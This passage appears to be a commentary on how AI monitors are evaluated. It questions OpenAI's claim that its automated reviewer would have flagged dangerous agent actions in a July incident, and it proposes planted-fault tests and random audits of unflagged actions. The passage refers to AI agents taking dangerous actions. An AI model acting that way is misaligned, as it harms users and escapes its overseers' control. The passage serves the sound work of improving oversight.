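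OpenAI says the automated reviewer in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the July incident. That is plausible, but OpenAI ran the reviewer on records of the incident after the fact, and a flag prevents harm only if it blocks the action or someone responds to it. A company could test both detection and response by planting harmless faults, counting how many the monitor misses, and timing how long each flagged agent keeps running. As with robots, reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the real actions that raised no alarm.
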